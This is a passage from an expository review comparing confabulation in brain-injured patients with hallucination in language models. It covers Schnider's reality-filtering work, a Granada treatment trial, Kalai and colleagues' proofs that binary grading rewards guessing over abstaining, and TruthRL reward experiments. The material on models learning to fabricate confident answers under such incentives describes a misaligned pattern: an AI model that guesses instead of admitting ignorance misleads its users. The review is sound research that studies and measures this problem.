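Kan's experiment favours the general account from Toronto, because a patient who accepts an unrelated name in a statement about the Ark has not mistaken the past for the present. Schnider could fairly object that this is not the kind of confabulation he studies. But a fabricating language model does something closer to Kan's task than to Schnider's, since it gets a fact wrong without confusing past and present. The Toronto account is therefore the better guide to models, even if Schnider is right about patients who try to leave the hospital.

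Evidence is mixed for the simpler idea that confabulators have amnesia plus poor executive function. In mixed groups of patients with brain damage, those with worse executive scores confabulate more, and some patients have stopped confabulating as their executive function recovered. But people with more brain damage tend to be worse at everything, so such a correlation could arise without a direct link. When Schnider's group compared patients who acted on their confabulations with equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate, executive tests did not distinguish the two groups in any of three studies.

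Tests of source memory, which require people to work out, consciously and with effort, where or when they learned something, did not distinguish confabulators either. This counts against a monitoring account that blames confabulation entirely on slow, deliberate checking. The results fit better with a fault in an earlier check that ordinary tests of reasoning and planning don't measure. Similarly, a language model's score on a reasoning benchmark may be poor evidence of whether it checks what it recalls.

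### The ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The Toronto group links the feeling of rightness to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Schnider points to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, specifically a part called area 13. The two regions overlap, because *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) includes part of area 13 in its definition of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The location of the damage therefore can't settle which theory is right.

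Schnider overlaid the brain scans of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months. The damage overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which is active in healthy people during the repeated picture task. He says that, leaving aside dementia and acute confusion, every known such patient with a confined lesion had damage there or in a region directly connected to it.

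Damage in this region seems close to necessary for the kind of confabulation Schnider studies, but it is far from sufficient. Only a minority of people with a typical lesion have lasting confusion about reality, and virtually all of them eventually recover, sometimes after many months. Schnider can't explain why only some patients are affected, and wonders whether they had more of the relevant cells in the damaged area.

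Damage here is also hard to interpret for practical reasons. It often follows a burst aneurysm, which surgeons may treat with a metal clip that makes a later MRI scan impossible. McCormick and colleagues add that such injuries tend to cut connections with the hippocampus and other areas in ways that are hard to establish, so a deficit may come from lost connections as well as from lost tissue.

Their review compares how damage to each of the two regions affects memory. In one study it covers, patients with ventromedial damage could describe a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, while patients with damage around the hippocampus could not. Another study asked for whole events lasting minutes or hours, and patients with ventromedial damage did badly. In a third, researchers recorded 16 events over an extended period and later tested people on them. Patients with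 prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and did not put them in order unprompted, but once they recalled an event, they could give just as much detail.

These results fit the idea that the memories survive and that the damage affects how patients find and manage them, but they don't show that the damaged region does the checking. McCormick and colleagues propose that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex starts forming a mental image and the hippocampus then builds the scene. If the region starts retrieval, it matters at the beginning of Moscovitch's sequence, and damage to it could produce false memories through bad cues alone. The experiments with implausible lures are therefore more valuable than the scans, because patients still made errors when most of the cueing and searching was removed.

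### A check that uses reward circuitry

Schnider's patients repeatedly act on expectations that never come true. The retired psychiatrist kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients of her own, although she never found them. Schnider compares this to a failure of extinction, the learning by which an animal stops responding to a signal once a reward no longer follows it. In monkeys, damage to area 13 specifically impairs extinction, unlike damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes. Area 13 also contains an unusually large number of neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive.

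Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses this same signal to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present. His group tested this on amnesic patients by showing them two faces and asking which one would have a target on its nose. Confabulating patients learned the rule as well as the other patients did, but when the target stopped appearing on the face they had learned to choose, they had much more difficulty switching to the other one. Across all the patients, this difficulty correlated strongly with disorientation, but other cognitive measures did not.

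A drug experiment provides further evidence. Dopamine neurons briefly fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive, so extra dopamine might mask the drop and weaken the filter. Schnider's group gave healthy volunteers a very hard version of the picture task. After a dose of l-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, the volunteers made more false claims to have seen a picture in the current round than after a dose of risperidone, which blocks dopamine. Other kinds of error did not increase in the same way. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from l-DOPA making people worse and how much from risperidone making them better.

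If Schnider is right, patients have a monitoring failure in a part of the reward system. That blurs the sharp distinction in the two accounts of language models, where reward operates in training and monitoring operates when the model answers. It does not mean that patients confabulate because they are rewarded for it. The orbitofrontal cortex also responds when people anticipate neutral events with no reward, and Schnider's group recorded a signal 200 to 300 milliseconds after such an event failed to happen. In another experiment, a missing reward did not activate the area when people had no need to change what they were doing. The signal seems to indicate that an expectation has failed and that behaviour should change.

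The overlap may go beyond extinction. In *Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)*, Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski and colleagues point out that the same region appears in theories of decision-making, where it represents value, and in theories of memory, where it automatically monitors whether a memory is true. According to recent theories of decision-making, people who judge the value of something also automatically estimate their confidence in that judgment. Confidence has a quadratic relation to value and is highest for things people value a great deal or hardly at all. So the brain may assess value and confidence together, although it doesn't follow that it confuses them.

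The hypothesis suggests one way training could cause a monitoring failure in language models. If a system learns to check its memories from expectations that failed, the quality of the check would depend on what the system learned from. But this is an analogy with a hypothesis about patients, and Schnider acknowledges that reality filtering is not yet a recognised brain function.

### Teaching patients to check

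Clinicians have often advised against constantly correcting patients who confabulate. If a mother believes her 30-year-old child is still a baby who needs feeding, it is easier to tell her that somebody has fed the baby than to convince her that the child has grown up. But a treatment that reduced confabulation by training patients to check their memories would be better evidence that failed monitoring causes confabulation than any comparison between groups, because it would change the supposed cause.

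Two earlier reports described one patient each. In one, therapists rewarded a man for pressing a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, because they believed that his swearing and his confabulation both came from poor self-monitoring. After 51 sessions he confabulated less, although nobody had treated the confabulation directly. In the other, a patient kept a diary, and over 76 sessions therapists confronted him with the differences between his confabulations and reality. Neither report had comparison patients, so neither could rule out natural recovery.

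*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial at a hospital in Granada with 20 patients who had all confabulated for at least three months without improving. Ten received nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. Five of those who waited then had the treatment, and the other five left the hospital before they could.

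In each session the patient studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a short news story or a photograph of a family wedding. He recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes, and said whether he had seen, heard or imagined each one and whether it came from him or the therapist. The therapist then went through his answers and pointed out every error, showing the original material again as proof. She also told patients to pay more attention, to think before answering, and that "not answering is better than guessing".

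The researchers tested both groups before and after the three weeks, on new material and without feedback. These are the average numbers of each kind of response:

| Group and time | Confabulations | Correct responses | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

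Five of the waiting patients had the treatment later and averaged 11.0 confabulations after it. Relatives and therapists reported that the change carried over to daily life. Before treatment, all ten treated patients acted on their confabulations, nine of them every day. Afterwards only one did, and only occasionally. The ten waiting patients acted on theirs daily at both times.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to the two accounts. The therapist had told patients that silence was better than a guess, which works much like a ternary reward. If the patients had only raised their criterion for answering, they would have stayed silent more often and given no more correct answers than before. Instead, Triviño and colleagues found no significant change in how often patients gave no response, and the number of correct answers nearly doubled. About 42 percent of the treated patients'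 answers were correct before the treatment and 84 percent after it. The waiting patients, by contrast, gave more answers after three weeks, and almost all of the extra ones were false.

The treatment also told patients to attend to the material, so they may have improved by learning it better rather than by checking their memories better. Standard memory tests provide slight evidence for better checking. In the 15 patients who eventually had the treatment, recall of a word list did not improve reliably, and they recognised about as many old words as before. But they wrongly recognised fewer new words (7.4, down from 12.5) and added fewer false words when recalling with hints (3.9, down from 12.8). This looks more like better rejection of false memories than better memory. Their scores for reasoning, verbal fluency and working memory did not change significantly, which again separates confabulation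 from general executive function. However, the comparison has no control group, because nobody repeated these tests after the waiting period alone.

The trial has other weaknesses. The head of the department assigned patients in sequence, and later by whether they lived in Granada. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients got no equivalent attention. The researchers analysed the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after they had the results. They write that the effect lasted beyond 18 months, but they tested only one patient at that point, who produced six confabulations. Three patients tested after three months averaged 14.7, which was above the treated group's average straight after treatment. The effect was so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, but its true size could be much smaller.

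The patients also differed from those in the other experiments. Half had had right-hemisphere strokes, only three had had an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, and the trial excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse. These differences may matter for Schnider's theory, because patients who can't learn from failed expectations should not benefit much from a therapist who shows them that they are wrong, yet these patients benefited quickly. Perhaps few of them had the deficit he describes, or perhaps patients with that deficit can learn from a therapist's clear evidence but not from an experience such as finding a courtroom empty.

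Triviño and colleagues think that three weeks is too short to restore a process that brain damage has destroyed. They suggest that the patients could still check their memories deliberately but never began to, because no competing memory came to mind to make them doubt. In a related theory, confabulators process too much irrelevant information, which inflates the feeling of rightness until later checks fail. Either way, the patients had a working check but didn't use it because they were falsely confident. After treatment, they expressed low certainty about the few confabulations they still produced. The speed of recovery is only indirect evidence that the check still worked, since brains can also compensate for what they have lost.

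The treatment combined practice in attending, searching and checking with an instruction to prefer silence to guessing, so the trial can't show which of these worked. Researchers could find out by giving some patients only the instruction and others only the feedback. If the instruction alone produced more silence but no more correct answers, and the feedback alone reduced false answers without increasing silence, researchers could distinguish the two explanations within the same group of patients.

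## Mathematical arguments about guessing and abstaining

Unlike the trial in Granada, a mathematical argument can separate incentives from failures of checking, because its author chooses which influences to include. Kalai and colleagues give two such arguments. The first shows that a base model will make false statements after pretraining even if all its training text is true. The second shows that a model graded only on correct answers should never abstain. Their paper is the main source for the incentive account, but only the second argument involves a reward for answering.

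### Generating true statements and recognising them

The pretraining argument compares writing text with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Kalai and colleagues start from a finite set of plausible statements, and they count "I don't know" as valid. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements, so errors can't come from bad data. A base model gives every statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to false ones.

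They call the sorting task Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution and carry the label "valid". The other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this task without further training if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of false statements. For any model at all, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

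error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the threshold and how often real text does.

The proof considers the two kinds of sorting mistake in turn. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens only when the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold. Each false statement appears in the sorting test with half the threshold probability, so the model generates any false statement it accepts at least twice as often as that statement appears in the test.

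The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose valid statements below the threshold make up 10 percent of real text. The test draws half its items from real text, so these statements add 5 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, 10 percent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because each statement below the threshold has a tiny probability and valid statements are few compared with false ones. Almost 10 percent of the model's output is therefore false, which is again about twice the misclassification rate.

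Only this second case matters for fabrication, because a model that has learned that people state birthdays, but not what the birthdays are, must still assign that probability to particular dates.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model's output landed above the threshold too rarely, scaling up the probabilities of everything above it would lower the training loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no such gap. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it measures how far the model's output departs from its training text, rather than whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declined every question it couldn't answer might state its confidence perfectly and still have a large δ, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

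The distinction matters for interpreting an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which left out prompts and abstentions. Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't imply that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must fabricate.

### When a fifth of the birthdays appear once

Birthdays are a good test case because nothing about a person predicts the date. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in a training corpus concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. They use it because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20 percent of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays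 the model has never seen.

No training method can help the model with those people's birthdays. Because the training never depended on them, the proof can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training finished. For this fifth of the cases, the model then does no better than a coin toss at telling right dates from wrong ones. That gives a misclassification rate of at least 10 percent, and doubling it gives an error rate of about 20 percent.

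The exact bound is lower than the paper's "at least 20 percent". For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", which subtracts about half a percentage point. A further term, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, allows for chance in a sample of N training examples. With a million examples, it subtracts almost 12 points and leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of under 8 percent. With 100 million, it subtracts 1.5 points and leaves 18 percent. The bound approaches 20 percent when the corpus is very large and the model's δ is near zero.

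The number of people whose birthdays appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many people's birthdays never appear in it. The model does not necessarily get the birthdays that appear once wrong, since it may have memorised them.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that comes very close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in its training data. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This learner perfectly separates the birthdays it has stored from those it hasn't, but it still fabricates about 20 percent of the time because it imitates text whose writers state birthdays.

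### How close this comes to a monitoring claim

According to a summary of Vempala's talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, pretrained models must hallucinate when they meet content they cannot classify as valid or invalid. This argument matches the monitoring account in one respect, because it traces errors to a failure to tell true statements from false ones. It contains no reward for answering over abstaining, since the pretraining loss is lowest when the model abstains exactly as often as its training text does.

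But telling 15 June from 16 June is a different task from noticing that you have no date stored. The learner that memorises birthdays fails at the first task and does the second perfectly. It still answers despite having a correct signal of ignorance, as in the unused-signal version of the monitoring account. The theorem therefore leaves open whether base models have such a signal, but shows that the signal would not be enough to stop them from guessing as long as they are trained to write what people write.

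Even perfect sorting guarantees few errors only when δ is small. A model could spread half its probability evenly over a million false statements and the other half over a thousand true ones. Each false statement would then have a probability of one in two million, below the threshold, and each true one a probability of one in two thousand, above it. The model would sort perfectly, yet half of what it wrote would be false. Its δ would be 0.5, which is too large for a well-fitted base model. Post-training removes the guarantee that δ is small, so an assistant could in principle have excellent internal information about what is true and still fabricate often.

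### Facts that recur

The singleton theorem's prediction is partly right. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in any large corpus. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists, CVs and publishers' pages, and invented references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this in 2024, writing that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about references or arithmetic.

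*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the 2025 paper, suggests that errors may come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The general bound covers this case because it holds whatever causes the sorting mistakes. The paper's clearest example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. When such a model predicts the word after "out of", it can't use the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence, so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time on average.

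The breadth of the bound is also a weakness. When a model invents a reference, the bound relates that error to poor sorting, but it doesn't explain why the model poorly sorts references it has seen often. We would need to know how the model stores and retrieves references to explain that.

The singleton rate also does not reliably predict how often a particular model will fabricate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem on trained models and tried to treat its bound as an equation. The coefficients varied so much with model type, capacity and data that they settled for the qualitative relationship. *Innovation* (2026) re-examines the theorem's assumptions. In one form, the bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption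 about the probabilities of facts to remove the dependence on corpus size.

### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the test-taker is. Suppose a question has a finite list of plausible answers, and the grader gives one point to at least one of them and nothing to an abstention. The test-taker doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, but since the grader accepts at least one, some answer must have a better than zero chance of being accepted. Guessing that answer has an expected score above zero, which is more than an abstention gets.

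The result also holds for a model that can search the web, because a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing. It doesn't hold for questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". BBQ, a test of social bias, includes such questions. For example, it asks which of two people probably committed a crime when nothing in the question indicates either.

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations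 gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a fabrication.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence, and the result is hardly surprising, since most exams for people work the same way. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues propose an indirect effect, in which developers use scores to choose data, methods and models, and so tend to keep whatever leads to successful guessing. That is plausible, but the survey covers only public tests, so it can't show how any company scored answers during reinforcement learning.

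The 2026 version shows how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. Someone who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors.

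### Penalties and confidence targets

Graders can make abstaining the better choice by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this cutoff Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

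A grader who starts from a confidence target t needs the same formula the other way round. Setting t = λ/(1 + λ) and solving for the penalty gives λ = t/(1 − t). For a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer, the results are:

| Grading | Expected score for answering | Answer only if surer than | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (no penalty) | 0.6 | 0% | Answer |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 50% | Answer |
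| Penalty of 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 75% | Abstain |

The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent. The correct penalty is 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), as in the 2026 version. In a test that copied the misprint, the penalty would conflict with the instruction to abstain below 75 percent. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile above 67 percent confidence, so a model that was 70 percent sure would score lower on average if it followed the instruction and abstained.

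Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns one point, an error earns nothing and an abstention earns 0.75, it is again best to answer only when more than 75 percent sure.

Kalai and colleagues want graders to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as many human exams do. If the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model can be best in general, because a model that abstains more will score better when the penalty is high and one that guesses more will score better when it is low. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every level by adjusting when it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. Graders can measure this by comparing the model's correct and wrong answers across several stated penalties, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

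### What binary grading leaves unrewarded

The proof about grading assumes a test-taker that has beliefs about which answers are likely to be right and picks the response with the highest expected score. It doesn't show that models have such usable beliefs, or that training leads them to the best policy. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient training with a penalty can instead drift towards refusing everything.

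Still, the proof suggests how the two accounts might be connected. Suppose two models each get 60 questions right when they answer all 100. One is 60 percent sure of every answer. The other is 90 percent sure of half its answers and 30 percent sure of the rest, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Under binary grading, both should answer everything, and both score 60. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the first model should abstain throughout and score zero. The second should answer only the 50 questions it is 90 percent sure of, which gives it 45 right, 5 wrong and a score of 30.

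Binary grading thus doesn't reward the second model for its better discrimination. A model still benefits from working out which candidate answer is most likely to be correct, but not from working out whether that answer is good enough to give. Training with a binary reward could therefore produce a monitoring failure, though the proof alone can't establish that it did.

The 2026 version adds a test of whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first with no mention of scoring and then with a stated scheme equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, all four scored higher when the question stated the scheme: GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07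 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46.

The rise in scores is more informative than the rise in abstention. All four scores started above zero, and withholding answers at random would have moved them towards zero. The models must therefore have withheld more wrong answers than right ones, unless the instruction also made them answer more accurately. The result fits the payoff-weighing version of the incentive account, and it is hard to explain if the models have no signal, or have one that never affects their answers.

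But the adjustment was far too small. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. Their criterion may have been too low, or they may have set it properly but been too confident in their answers, and the scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

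The same experiment tried a simple outside check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This kind of check would have caught the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the check reduced errors but lowered accuracy in every model, by 13 points in Grok 4. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. So a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out, even though it reduced errors.

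Real users rarely state a penalty for errors, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstains well when exam instructions specify the penalty may misjudge how serious an error would be when someone asks about a medicine.

### Proofs that errors are inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a broader conclusion, that hallucination is inevitable for any language model, however large. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second about the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one input. A companion theorem states that each model makes infinitely many errors, but its printed construction assigns input k to model "k mod (k + 1)", which is always k, so each model is assigned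 only one input. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would repair the proof.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. A model that must answer yes or no for every program will therefore be wrong infinitely often.

These proofs don't show that a model must fabricate, because they leave no room for abstaining. The halting proof allows only yes or no as outputs. In the proof by listing, the truth is by definition something other than what the model said, so a model that says "I don't know" counts as hallucinating, just as binary grading scores that response the same as a wrong answer.

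Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Their system uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it leaves nearly every question unanswered. Their own bound does not rule it out, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, which makes its δ very large.

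*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), which compares several theories of hallucination, cites formal work on language generation that finds a trade-off between producing only valid text and covering the full range of valid text. A system that answers from a fixed list gives up almost all of that range. This makes it a poor assistant but a useful counterexample, because it shows that a system can avoid errors even where it can't avoid ignorance. Simple factual errors, such as a wrong birthday, can also be explained without appealing to unsolvable problems.

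### Fabrication as a result of limited memory

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This is true, but a model that runs out of room could forget some facts and answer "I don't know" when asked about them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask why it would fabricate instead. Their answer is the most serious challenge to the idea that permission to abstain would be enough to prevent fabrication.

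One analysis concerns a task in which abstaining is easy. The known facts form a finite set within a vast universe of plausible claims, and everything outside the set counts as false. The model sees a claim and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs to the set. In the pretraining argument of Kalai and colleagues, the model is pushed to spread probability over birthdays it has never seen. That pressure is absent here because every unseen claim counts as false, so memory is the only constraint.

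A similar problem arises with the Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set. It never rejects a member, but it wrongly accepts a small share of non-members. Guo and Li's theorem gives the minimum memory for such tasks when facts are rare among plausible claims. A filter that accepts every fact and a share ε of false claims needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so halving the share of false claims it accepts adds one bit per fact. Accepting 1 percent of false claims takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million takes about 20.

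They then work out the best use of limited memory when the score is logarithmic loss, a standard measure that penalizes confident errors heavily. The best model gives high confidence to all the facts and zero confidence to most false claims, but it gives the remaining false claims the same confidence as the facts.

This would be an extreme case of the false-signal version of the monitoring account. A false claim that got through would look just like a fact, so a higher threshold couldn't remove it without removing the facts too. This could happen even if discrimination were good on average. If 1 percent of false claims got through, the AUROC would be 0.995, but a person has 364 wrong birthdays, so three or four of them would seem as certain as the right one.

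Guo and Li found the predicted tendency in small models trained from scratch on random strings, and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs. They also prove a more general limit, which doesn't assume that the model uses its memory optimally. Any method that answers when a score passes a threshold must trade off accepting false claims against rejecting facts. Processing the scores afterwards can't overcome this trade-off, but more memory can, which may be why giving models documents to consult reduces fabrication.

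The theorem covers facts with no pattern and treats each claim as a separate yes-or-no question. It doesn't establish how much of a commercial model's fabrication comes from limited capacity. Such models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that the share available for any one family of arbitrary facts may be small, because capacity goes first to language and reasoning, which reduce the training loss more. The three birthdays for Kalai don't look like this kind of error, because they varied. The same wrong date on every attempt would fit better.

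## Training experiments that change what is rewarded

A mathematical argument can show which way of answering earns the most points, but a model may not learn to answer that way. Researchers therefore train models under different rewards and compare how they answer. Models that were never rewarded for answering are a useful baseline.

### Models that nobody rewarded for answering

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small language model from scratch on histories, scriptures, medical works and poems in Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. The model had no post-training. The team then measured its perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability, on three sets of 92 historical statements. The first set described real events. The second described invented ones, such as a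 Tang emperor ordering a general to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented action to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying after he passed the imperial examination of 1057.

The model's average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. Each full statement about a real event appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them. But it may have responded to familiar phrases rather than to true events. A phrase from one real statement, about a general marching from Longxi, appears 40 times in the training text, while the phrase about conquering the Arab Empire never appears.

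The team also generated dozens of answers to each question in a set and counted expressions such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3 percent of answers on familiar topics and only 3.5 percent on unfamiliar ones. Officials in Classical Chinese texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, and the model had learned to copy this courtesy. The difference may not be reliable, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. However, expressions of ignorance showed no upward trend during training, while the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew.

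Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on seven English and Japanese models. Including their own model, six of the eight gave real history a lower perplexity than invented history, and the two exceptions were the smallest Japanese models. None of the eight expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar topics. GPT-2 XL, an English model, continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

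So models can fabricate even if they were never rewarded for answering, as the pretraining argument of Kalai and colleagues predicts. The result also resembles the unused-signal version of the monitoring account, but only loosely. The team measured perplexity on one set of prompts and expressions of ignorance on another, so the result can't show that the model had a signal of ignorance when it produced any particular fabrication.

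Pretraining also gives a base model little reason to connect such a signal to the words "I don't know", because in the training text those words describe what the writer doesn't know, which has little to do with what the model has stored.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model's uncertainty can also show up as different answers to the same question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer.

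More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, meaning that their answers to the same question agreed with each other more often than they were right. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 had shown a similar loss of calibration on multiple-choice questions.

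Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose a base model gives 70 percent of its probability to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time. It could lower its training loss by moving some of that probability elsewhere, and pretraining is good at finding such easy improvements. But the model can do this only if it has information about how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they usually couldn't predict their final answer in advance and were poorly calibrated.

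Reinforcement learning doesn't create the same pressure. If a model earns a point for each correct answer, it scores highest by always giving the most likely answer, even if that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Other kinds of post-training can also harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model: the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two, although its training rewarded preferred responses rather than correct ones.

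This kind of calibration doesn't prevent fabrication, because someone who asks for a birthday only once still sees a confident date. Post-training could also make a model settle on one wrong date, and then asking repeatedly would not reveal the problem.

### Binary and ternary rewards on the same models

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the incentive account more directly by training copies of two small post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same factual questions with different rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

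The training used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model generates a group of several responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

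Suppose a group has just two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the binary reward both score −1, which is also the average, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the ternary reward the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, and training favours the abstention.

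If the second response is correct instead of wrong, the abstention scores below average under both rewards and becomes less likely. The binary reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely.

In the experiments, models trained with the binary reward soon stopped abstaining almost entirely, while those trained with the ternary reward continued to abstain. The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates of correct and wrong answers.

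| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

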